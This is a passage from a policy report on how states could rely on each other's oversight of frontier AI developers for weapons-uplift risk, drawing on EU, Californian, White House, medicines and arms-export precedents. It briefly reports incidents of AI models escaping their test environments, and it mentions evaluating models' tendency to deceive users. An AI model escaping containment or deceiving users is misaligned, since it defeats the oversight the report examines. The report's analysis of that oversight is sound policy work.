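The approach also makes model updates easier to handle. A law about models must define a new model, which is hard because developers make new products by fine-tuning old models, combining them and adding software to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a company report regularly on any major new capabilities and on the tests it used to look for them. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new tool. A relying authority would then not need to decide whether the October version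 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the same product as the June version.

This is an argument about which companies a law should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the law should require of them, mentioning options from basic disclosure to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants. They do not claim that a well-run company could skip testing its models. Their paper therefore supports supervising companies, but offers little support for accepting a company's certificate in place of evidence about what its models can do.

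### Objections to the company as the target

A developer might split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers an attempt would be obvious. This is convincing within one country, but a relying authority abroad would have to trust the home authority to notice the attempt.

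They are less confident about dangerous models from smaller companies. If models well behind the frontier become able to help with biological weapons, a law for the biggest spenders will miss some of the risk. They admit they have no very good answer for those models, though they think the largest developers would still need special rules. This is a large gap for a recognition agreement on weapons risk, because a small firm that trained an open-weight model further on specialized biology could fall outside every recognized process.

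The company would still judge which decisions are likely to bring a substantial gain. Boeing's engineers made a similar judgement about MCAS and did not regard it as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that capabilities are hard to detect and measure under any law, and claim only that their approach avoids the added difficulty of defining a model.

### What the EU code requires before release

The EU's AI Act gives special duties to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious harm on a large scale. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can show that it meets those duties. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter matters only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. These companies may comply another way, and following the code is not, by its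 own terms, conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A company that signs the code first writes a framework describing how it assesses risks and what safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous. The framework must be ready at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and the company must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. At least once a year after release, the company reviews whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it.

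Before releasing a model, the company carries out a full assessment:

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm. CBRN risk is always on the list, as one of four risks that ALLAI (2025) notes the code singles out.
2. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The code's examples of methods include trials of human uplift, red-teaming, and unclassified substitutes for tests that would need classified material.
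3. It compares the results with its own criteria, allowing a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards, restricts or withholds the model, and assesses the risk again.

The company both sets the thresholds and runs the tests. For CBRN, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The code does not specify where those tiers lie, so one developer could set its critical tier at useful help for a complete novice and another at useful help for a trained biologist, and both could comply if they justified the choice. Amazon's results varied sharply with the criterion, which shows how much can depend on this choice.

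The code is stricter about elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), its appendix on testing requires methods that are at least state of the art and that match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. Testers might give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. The safety margin must also allow for abilities the testers may have failed to bring out. Companies therefore gain less from weak testing, although "state of the art" leaves room for argument about how hard they should have tried.

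The company submits the results to the AI Office in a model report. The report must justify the decision to proceed and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It describes how testers elicited and scored the model, and compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. The company must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and many more if the AI Office asks. The AI Office could use these samples to catch grading errors that a summary of results would hide, like the one that lowered Singapore's mathematics score.

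A foreign authority would see much less than the AI Office, because the public receives only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Even the AI Office may not see everything, because a company may redact its report where national security law requires it. An American developer could have to redact weapons tests based on classified knowledge. The EU would then be judging the company's process without the evidence that matters most for CBRN risk, and a third country relying on the EU's judgement might not know that this evidence was missing.

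### Updates and "similarly safe" models under the code

A company must update its model report when it has reason to believe its justification for release no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It may reuse earlier results that still apply.

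A company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's abilities have not changed or a stronger model will replace it within a month. Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a set amount of training or time.

These duties cover more than a Common Criteria certificate does, since they include changes in tools and in the outside world. They also leave more to the developer, which decides, instead of the authority, whether a change undermines its earlier reasoning. If the developer sees no effect on weapons risk, it will not start a new assessment, and the AI Office may not learn of the change until the next scheduled report.

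The code sets fewer requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already shown to comply. According to an encyclopedia article on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the company compares the models' benchmark results and other characteristics, such as architecture. If the comparison shows that the model qualifies, the company does not have to use outside evaluators, give them free access after release, produce the six-monthly report or publish a summary of its model report.

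This is effectively recognition inside one company, because a conclusion about the old model carries over to the new one. It rarely works between companies, since a developer usually lacks the necessary information about a competitor's model. It saves specialists' time on small updates, but for weapons risk it could go wrong if two models perform alike on general benchmarks and one has learned more about, for example, growing viruses. The company has to compare the models separately for each risk, which helps only if its tests cover the knowledge that changed. An authority relying on the company's conclusion would want to know which model in the series last had a full assessment, and what outside evaluators found when they tested that model.

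### Who checks the tester in Europe

Independent evaluators must test a model before release unless it is similarly safe to another model or the company can't find anyone qualified despite reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute says the evaluators' access should include the version with the fewest safeguards and, where relevant, the model's internal calculations. The company chooses the evaluator and explains its choice to the AI Office, or justifies the exemption if it used none.

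The think tank interface wanted a narrower exemption, open only to a company that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. It also asked the AI Office to accredit evaluators. Without accreditation, a foreign authority could not tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one. But qualified assessors are scarce, and their results are hard to compare without technical standards for capability tests, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges.

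After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. It may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing the findings would increase the risk. Information about weapons could easily qualify for this exception.

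Inspecting a company's documents would reveal little about how well it does all this. METR (2025), a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, published a free template for a framework based on the code, with sections on risk tiers, evaluation standards and model reports. Templates like this help smaller developers, but they also let a company produce a complete framework before it has tested anything. Other countries would therefore have very little reason to rely on a certificate that a framework contains the required parts.

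### California: publish the process, then follow it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies powers to verify what they report. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

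The Act combines the two kinds of trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test models against them and decide whether to release a model. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a CBRN weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

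A company must then follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. When the company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report regularly to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from models it uses internally. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a modification is substantial, so California, like the EU, largely leaves that decision to the developer.

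The Act does not require an outside evaluation. A company must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk and disclose how far they took part, but it could report that they did little. The 2025 policy report that shaped the law called third-party risk assessments essential (Inside Global Tech, 2025), so the Act is weaker than that report might suggest. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. For now, California could most easily certify that a company had published its framework and filed its reports, but it would have to investigate to certify that the company had kept its promises.

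### Accepting another government's rules as compliance

SB 53 allows limited recognition of federal incident-reporting rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer can then meet California's reporting duty by declaring that it intends to follow the designated federal rules and following them. If it breaks them, it also violates SB 53.

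The provision covers only incident reports. A company could not use it to replace its published framework, risk assessments or summaries for each release, and it does not extend to foreign rules. California would therefore accept the same information by a different route, without giving up any judgement about whether a model is dangerous.

Even this would be difficult to extend to the EU, because its deadlines for reporting incidents differ from California's. California normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten for a death. Neither set of deadlines is stricter for every kind of incident, so an official comparing them would have to decide which kinds matter most.

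OpenAI had asked for much broader recognition. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2025, it proposed that California treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed a parallel framework such as the EU code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared companies from preparing similar documents for several governments, and California from building expertise that others already had.

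OpenAI's proposal is weak because it treats a commitment as if it were a result. A signature on the EU code shows what a company has promised, and the EU does not treat even adherence to the code as conclusive. California would therefore have given the signature more weight than the EU does. A federal testing agreement has a similar problem, because it gives an agency access to models without guaranteeing that the agency will find them safe. A better version of the proposal would let a company submit its EU model report in California and leave the state free to judge the contents.

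Under the EU code, companies listing the risks that a model might pose must take account of relevant information from bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for the purpose. The code's example is the international network of AI institutes. A warning from a foreign institute could therefore enter a European assessment, though the AI Office would not have to accept the institute's conclusion.

### The White House accord and its auditors

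Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears under SpaceX in later statements, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026) describes four layers of control in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

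The accord mentions biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks to monitor, but Mascellino's summary does not list radiological or nuclear ones. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message as "police yourselves". Amazon, which ran the large uplift study, has not signed it.

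The original text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. No date applies to the auditors' work itself, so a company could hire an auditor on time and still have no completed audit for years.

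It is also unclear how much the auditors will look at weapons. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes one passage of the December statement, which is about preventing models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. The passage reflects recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. An auditor who concentrated on that risk could give a favourable opinion without examining uplift.

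Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not say who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from formal requirements, but the gap is real. A company could meet its commitment even if its auditor had agreed to a narrow scope or assessed controls that the auditor had helped to design. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, use defined criteria and undergo independent quality review. The EU's version of Common Criteria already imposes such rules on laboratories and certifiers.

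The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the self-regulatory body for American securities brokers. If several governments helped to set the tests, more than one of them could accept the results, but if only the companies set them, the testing would still be self-assessment, shared among competitors.

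In September, a coalition led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked President Trump to publish the federal government's separate, confidential framework for reviewing models. Fortune quoted one critic who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A foreign authority cannot judge whether a secret procedure is equivalent to its own.

| Rules | Who tests for weapons uplift | Who checks the tester | What a certificate could attest |
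|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The developer, with outside evaluators unless an exemption applies | The AI Office, using the model report and samples of test output | That the developer completed the required assessment of a model and reported the results |
| SB 53 | The developer, under its own published framework | State authorities; outside evaluators only where the company chooses to use them | That the developer published its framework and, after an investigation, that it followed it |
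| White House accord | The developer, through its internal controls | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | That the auditor considered the controls effective, by criteria that the accord does not define |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two signatories have gone further than the accord requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them with government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

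OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator inside the company can see things that an outsider would have to know to ask for. They might find a worrying test result that the published report omitted, like the pilot's slow reaction in a simulator that Boeing never reported to the FAA. They could also follow updates as the company makes them, instead of waiting for it to decide that one is significant.

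The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect because they work for public authorities with legal powers, while METR has only the access a company agrees to give. The agreed scopes at OpenAI matter for the same reason, since a favourable report on a model's tendency to deceive users would not be evidence about its knowledge of nerve agents. Because METR works at both companies, a mistake in its methods could affect the assessments of two leading developers.

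Weapons findings will probably be the most heavily redacted. If an authority relying on the report cannot read the full version in confidence, the evaluators could at least state whether the redactions remove anything that would change a reader's conclusion. Apart from the problem of redaction, the evaluators' right to publish criticism protects foreign governments better than a certificate does, because a certificate normally records only that the company passed.

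### How much depends on the company's judgement

A developer may have to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time required these safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. In one trial, described in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%.

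Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold. It released Sonnet 4 under the ordinary safeguards. The trial was one of several tests behind these decisions, and none of them automatically determined the outcome. Anthropic had to judge that the improvement with Opus 4, from 25% to 63%, was too close to the threshold and that the improvement with Sonnet 4, from 25% to 42%, was not.

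The decision on Opus 4 was cautious, though commercial pressure would more naturally favour less caution. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. Another company with the same results might have kept the ordinary safeguards for both models and explained its reasons in an equally thorough report. An auditor who checked only whether each company had followed its own policy could have certified both companies. To find out which company was right, a relying authority would have needed the trial data, a threshold of its own and enough expertise in biology to apply it.

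## Judging whole foreign systems equivalent: medicines inspection and arms exports

A state that cannot judge each AI developer for itself could decide that a partner's authorities are good enough to do it. No state has publicly done this for AI, but the United States has done it in two other fields. Since 2017 it has relied on European inspectors to check medicine factories in Europe, and the EU has relied on American inspectors in return. Since 2024 the United States has allowed many arms exports to Britain and Australia without a licence, because it judged those countries' export controls comparable to its own.

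### The medicines agreement of 1998 and its replacement

Medicine makers must follow good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on raw materials, procedures, laboratories and the investigation of faults. Inspectors visit factories to check that they do. Without an agreement, Irish and American inspectors could both visit a factory in Ireland that also sells to the United States to check the same things.

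The United States and the European Community first agreed to rely on each other's inspections in 1998, but the FDA acknowledges in its *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) that they never fully implemented the part on medicines. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates medicines regulation in the EU, confirms this in its *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) but does not give a reason.

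The 1998 *Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)*, agreed between the United States and the European Community, counted two systems as equivalent if each side's inspections gave the other enough information to tell whether a factory had met the legal requirements. Its replacement, *Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017), keeps almost the same definition for the EU's assessment of the FDA, but the FDA instead decides whether each European authority is "capable". This may have made it easier for the FDA to accept authorities that work differently, although the 1998 definition did not require identical procedures either. The two sides had also spent years on joint pilot projects, which the EMA says helped the new agreement.

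Under the new text, the arrangement would have ended if the FDA had not assessed every EU authority for human medicines by 15 July 2019, provided the authorities had submitted complete files on time.

### How the FDA assessed 28 inspectorates

The EU had to assess only one authority, the FDA. EU officials audited the FDA's inspection programme and watched inspections of American sites, according to BioPharm International, and the EU gave its approval in June 2017. The FDA had to assess the authorities of 28 countries, because each member state inspects its own factories.

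It applied seven criteria. An authority needed the legal power to inspect, sound handling of conflicts of interest, the ability to evaluate and reduce risks, proper oversight of its factories, sufficient resources, qualified inspectors, and the means to protect the public from bad medicines. Each authority had to send a file that included:

- a report from the Joint Audit Programme, in which European authorities audit one another, with the full report of an inspection that the auditors had watched;
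- four inspection reports in total, with the training records of the inspectors who wrote them;
- a conflict-of-interest questionnaire signed by one of the authority's leaders;
- its procedures for training inspectors and finalizing reports;
- a list of the factories it oversaw.

The FDA was entitled to three months' notice of the audit so that it could send an observer. After receiving a translation of the complete file, it had 70 days to decide. Its two assessment teams could assess only two authorities at a time.

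The file gave the FDA evidence of how inspectors worked in practice. An authority with excellent manuals and careless inspectors would have had trouble hiding that carelessness in the observed inspection and the reports. But four reports are a small sample, and inspectors may work more carefully when auditors are watching.

The FDA met every deadline in the schedule. The table combines the deadlines with the acceptance dates that EMA lists. It also includes Britain, which the trade news report *MRA* lists among the first eight.

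| Deadline | Assessments due | Countries whose authorities the FDA accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2017 | 8 | Austria, Britain, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden |
| 1 March 2018 | 4 | Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Romania |
| 1 June 2018 | 2 | Ireland, Lithuania |
| 1 December 2018 | 6 | Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Portugal |
| 15 July 2019 | 8 | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia |

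The authorities submitted their files in batches, so the order was not a ranking. Germany, with one of Europe's largest medicines industries, was among the last.

The EU also waited until the FDA had accepted every member state's authority before it waived import tests. Importers normally have to test each batch of medicine that enters the EU. On 11 July 2019, when the FDA accepted Slovakia, the last member state, the EU waived those tests for human medicines made and tested in the United States. American exporters therefore had a reason to want even the smallest authorities accepted.

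An authority that the FDA had not yet accepted could ask an accepted one to inspect a factory on its territory, so the FDA did not have to send its own team. Similarly, a small AI institute with no biologists could ask a recognized partner to test a model.

### Limits on a recognized inspectorate

The FDA recognized some authorities only for certain kinds of factory. According to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, Malta's recognition for human medicines excludes sterile drugs, biological products and highly potent drugs. Slovakia's covers only chemically made active ingredients for medicines taken by mouth, and only in factories that make a single product. The FDA accepted Slovakia four days before the whole arrangement could have lapsed, and the narrow scope may have helped it do so in time.

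An AI agreement could limit recognition in the same way, by accepting a partner's findings on chemical weapons but not on biological ones.

For every country, the arrangement excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, immunological products for animals, and advanced therapies, such as those based on genes or cells. The two sides were supposed to consider vaccines and plasma-derived medicines by July 2022. The FDA later postponed the question to July 2025, and in June 2026 EMA still listed these products as awaiting a decision. The arrangement has covered veterinary medicines since May 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the authorities responsible for them on 29 May 2026.

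Even for covered products, the 2017 text defines acceptance as relying on the "factual findings" in the other side's inspection documents, not on its verdict. Each side can refuse a document for reasons such as inconsistencies in the report or defects in the product, but it has to explain why. It can also ask the other side to inspect a factory again. If the other side declines, the side that asked can send its own inspectors.

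Both sides also kept a general right to inspect factories in each other's territory, so the relying authority doesn't have to prove that its partner has failed before it inspects. The text describes such visits as an exception and requires written notice, and the local authority may join. If the relying authority loses confidence in its partner altogether, it can suspend recognition, but it must give objective reasons and discuss what would restore it.

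Recognition also depends on continued checks. Each European authority needs an audit every five to six years, which the FDA may observe. If an authority goes six years without one, the FDA can audit it directly. Between audits, the two sides alert each other to recalls, quality defects and changes to their inspection procedures. Because recognition applies to the inspectorate, a new production line does not require a new agreement.

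### What recognition saved

Neither EMA's account nor the FDA's page on the agreement gives the number of inspections avoided. *Foreign Drug Inspections*, by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, counts the FDA's inspections by country from 2016 to 2019, but that period ends just after the FDA accepted the last authorities. Any fall in inspections in Europe could also have had other causes. Savings are plausible, because EU states no longer duplicate the FDA's inspections and the EU expects the FDA not to duplicate theirs, but after nine years the public evidence does not show how large the savings are.

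After a pilot programme, the EU nevertheless extended its reliance on the FDA in October 2025 to cover inspections of factories in third countries. Member states decide case by case whether to use an FDA report, and may postpone their own inspection if the report is good enough.

### The legal test for arms exports

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, announced in September 2021. The three countries plan to equip Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and develop advanced military technology together. The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations normally require companies to get the State Department's permission to export weapons, military technical data and related services, and foreign recipients need permission again before they pass them on.

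In December 2023 Congress ordered the president to decide within 120 days whether Australia and Britain qualified for an exemption. Under the U.S. Code, each country had to exempt the United States from its own controls and have a system "comparable" to the American one. The system had to contain seven elements:

- conditions on handling American defence items, including written American approval before re-export to a third country;
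- binding commitments from users about what they will do with the items;
- a procedure like a watchlist, and cooperation with American law enforcement;
- a list of controlled items that covers everything exported under the exemption;
- controls on technology sent by electronic or other intangible means;
- controls on giving unclassified defence information to foreign nationals;
- penalties for violations.

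Most of these elements protect American technology after it leaves the United States, so "comparable" meant something different from "equivalent" in the medicines agreement. Under that agreement, European inspectors could use their own methods if their reports gave the FDA enough information. To be judged comparable, Britain and Australia had to have controls that enforced American conditions on American goods.

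Congress also made the AUKUS test slightly easier than its general rule for exempting other countries. The test does not require a country to control arms brokering or to cooperate with American intelligence agencies against foreign attempts to acquire weapons, both of which the general rule recommends.

### From the first determination to the positive one

The State Department did not certify either country by the first deadline, 20 April 2024. In *Continued Progress on AUKUS Defense Trade Integration* (2024), published the day before, it welcomed their progress and said it expected to finalize the exemptions within another 120 days. The international law firm Hogan Lovells wrote more bluntly in *BIS and DDTC take steps to update US export controls* that the department had declined to certify the two countries. The law required a fresh assessment at least every 120 days, with a written account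 of what each country still had to do.

The US Commerce Department, which controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses, had already announced on 18 April that it was significantly reducing its own licensing requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Significantly Streamlines Export Controls For Australia And The United Kingdom* (2024)).

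The main public changes before August were legal. By April, Australia had passed an Act with an exemption for the United States and Britain, but it still had to consult on the regulations that would put parts of the Act into effect, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *US, UK, Australia further boost defence trade cooperation* (2024). The governor-general approved those regulations on 18 July. Britain created a general licence that lets approved companies ship listed military and dual-use items between the three countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024).

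On 15 August the State Department announced that both systems were comparable, according to Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption*. The American exemption took effect on 1 September, the same day as Australia's new Act and regulations, so the department approved Australia's new rules before they had been used. But it had long experience of defence trade with both countries, including more limited exemptions under treaties that took effect in 2012 and 2013. Its detailed justification went to two congressional committees, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gave to that experience.

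### Technologies outside the exemption

Congress excluded large rockets and drones from the exemption, along with much of the technology for them. It also excluded toxic and biological agents, their associated equipment, and items specific to designing and testing nuclear weapons. The United States kept its own control over most of the items closest to CBRN weapons, even though it had judged the systems of two of its closest allies comparable.

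The US State Department added further exclusions for policy reasons. The Excluded Technology List in its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) includes launchers for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, much submarine technology, and certain classified countermeasures. Between the proposal in May and the rule in August, the department dropped a general exclusion of source code and added some classified equipment for intelligence work to the list. It promised to review the list every year for the first five years.

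Exporters using the exemption have to decide for themselves whether an item is on the list. Some companies asked for a narrower exclusion of missile technology that would have required them to interpret an international agreement. The US State Department refused in its final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). It reasoned that a company's mistake in a licence application is less dangerous because officials still review the application, while a mistake under an exemption may go unnoticed until the item has been exported. The department therefore made the exclusion broader to reduce reliance on self-assessment.

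Over three months, about 18% of licence requests for Britain and Australia concerned items that the list excluded from the exemption. The department processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days. Britain and Australia have their own lists, and the department does not expect the three lists ever to match perfectly, because the countries' underlying controls differ.

The medicines agreement and AUKUS both extended general trust but excluded some cases, as the Common Criteria arrangement does by capping the assurance levels it covers. Excluding tests based on classified weapons knowledge from an AI agreement would do much the same damage as a broad security exception, because those tests provide much of the evidence on weapons uplift.

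### Vetting companies inside a recognized system

British and Australian companies must each become an Authorized User before they can use the exemption, even though their countries have qualified. A company applies through its own government and signs terms that bind it to American rules, and both that government and the State Department must approve it. Anyone with access to the defence items needs this status, and that often includes freight forwarders. American companies need only be registered with the State Department and eligible for licences.

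One company told the department that it was counterproductive to vet businesses that Britain or Australia had already vetted. The department disagreed, saying that approval by both governments ensures comprehensive vetting. By December 2025 more than 700 British and Australian organizations had been through the process.

This second check weakens the claim that the United States trusts its partners' systems as a whole. The American government no longer reviews each covered transfer, but it still reviews every company that receives one and must still approve most re-exports to third countries. That may be a sensible compromise where a single bad recipient could do great harm. An AI agreement could copy it by recognizing a partner's oversight in general while requiring both states to approve each developer.

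The exemption has grown since 2024. The final rule, published on 30 December 2025, added a separate exemption that lets companies move items already exported under a licence in support of the three countries' armed forces abroad. *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the defence act for 2026 also ended the requirement to notify Congress before large exempt transfers. But the exemption applies only to commercial sales. An American official testified in 2023 that the "vast majority" of defence trade with Australia went through government-to-government sales, and the State Department is not changing that process.

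### Written law, observed practice and political choice

The FDA looked at how each inspectorate worked before accepting it. In the AUKUS case, the legal test and the public announcements focused on the laws each country had adopted. The FDA's approach would be more informative for AI weapons risk, because two countries with identical laws could differ greatly in their ability to test a model. Assessors could watch an institute elicit dangerous capabilities from a model and read several of its past reports in full. Only a few countries would need assessing at first, since few have institutes that can do this work.

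Written law is easier to compare, and even an institute with excellent testers needs the legal power to demand a model and stop its release. But good laws can also fail in practice, as the United States found with Canada, which had long had its own exemption from American arms licensing. In April 1999 the State Department removed several kinds of item from the exemption after what it described as unauthorized exports and re-exports. Canada agreed to improve its controls, and once it had, in 2001, the department significantly expanded the exemption again. Recognition survived because the United States could narrow the exemption without ending it.

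Politics influenced the two agreements differently. In the medicines case, the FDA judged each authority by published criteria and had to explain any refusal in enough detail for the authority to correct the problem. Political leaders influenced these decisions mainly through the deadlines. The EU could also end the arrangement if a dispute over an assessment remained unresolved, which gave the FDA a reason not to refuse an authority without strong evidence.

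In the AUKUS case, elected politicians chose the candidates, wrote the test and made the decision. Companies asked the State Department to include Canada in the new framework, but the department replied that the law did not allow this. According to Bloomberg's *US Eases Export Controls for Aukus Alliance With Australia, UK* (2024), the positive finding removed a point of contention with the defence industry and members of Congress. It also served a partnership created partly to counter China. The incentives therefore favoured a positive finding, and the public cannot examine the full reasoning behind it, though none of this shows that the finding was wrong.

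Congress limited the president's power to suspend the exemption. The president may suspend it if a partner stops giving the United States a comparable exemption. The president may also suspend it if the partner's controls are no longer comparable and a substantial change in circumstances makes suspension necessary to protect vital American interests. In either case, two congressional committees must receive a detailed written justification. When the White House asked AI developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from the British institute, no such rule required it to justify the request.

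## Certifying national AI oversight systems

The United States assessed European inspectorates and British and Australian export controls for its own use. An international body could instead assess each state once, on behalf of all the others. Ten states would need 90 assessments to assess each other individually, while a common body would need ten. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a body, the International AI Organization (IAIO). It would certify states for how well they oversee AI, and each state would continue to supervise its own companies.

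The proposal covers civilian AI, meaning all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Civilian AI includes the commercial models that governments now test for weapons uplift.

### What a certified state would have to do

The IAIO would write minimum standards together with national regulators. It would then check whether each state had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. States could choose their own way of meeting the standards, but Trager and colleagues sketch one version in which a state licenses three things:

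- frontier models trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10^24 operations, after the developer has told the regulator about the data, training method and hardware, and the developer or a third party has evaluated the risks;
- companies that train models above a certain size, which must show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules in the past;
- data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 specialized chips, which may not serve unlicensed companies and must report customers who train frontier models.

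The IAIO would have no power to punish anyone. Certified states would instead refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell them chips and other inputs. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties tied to trade were much more likely to achieve their aims. The IAIO could require states to adopt these trade restrictions in order to be certified. Enforcement would then be automatic unless states agreed to change the rules. But persuading states to join at the start would be harder, and the arrangement could collapse if a few large markets left.

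*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major states could start the regime and that their trade rules would give others a reason to join. A state too small to build its own regulator could ask the International AI Organization (IAIO) to monitor its companies, but the state would impose any penalties itself.

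For weapons risk, a trade ban would pressure governments but would not keep dangerous models out. An attacker needs only an internet connection or a copy of a model's weights. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products. The pressure would be weakest on the United States, where the leading developers are based. If the United States were uncertified, other countries would have to refuse products made with models that many of their own companies use.

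### How aviation audits separate law from practice

The closest existing model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with more than 190 member states. It audits each state's system for overseeing aviation and publishes how far the state complies with ICAO standards. The audits cover five areas of regulation, including legislation and operating instructions, and three areas of implementation, including licensing and the resolution of safety problems. Auditors can therefore record that a state has complete laws but that its officials leave known problems unsolved. ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" if a state may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft properly.

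The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, goes further in judging practice. Its assessors examine a country's laws and also judge how far the country achieves 11 defined outcomes. The task force also publishes lists of countries with weak controls.

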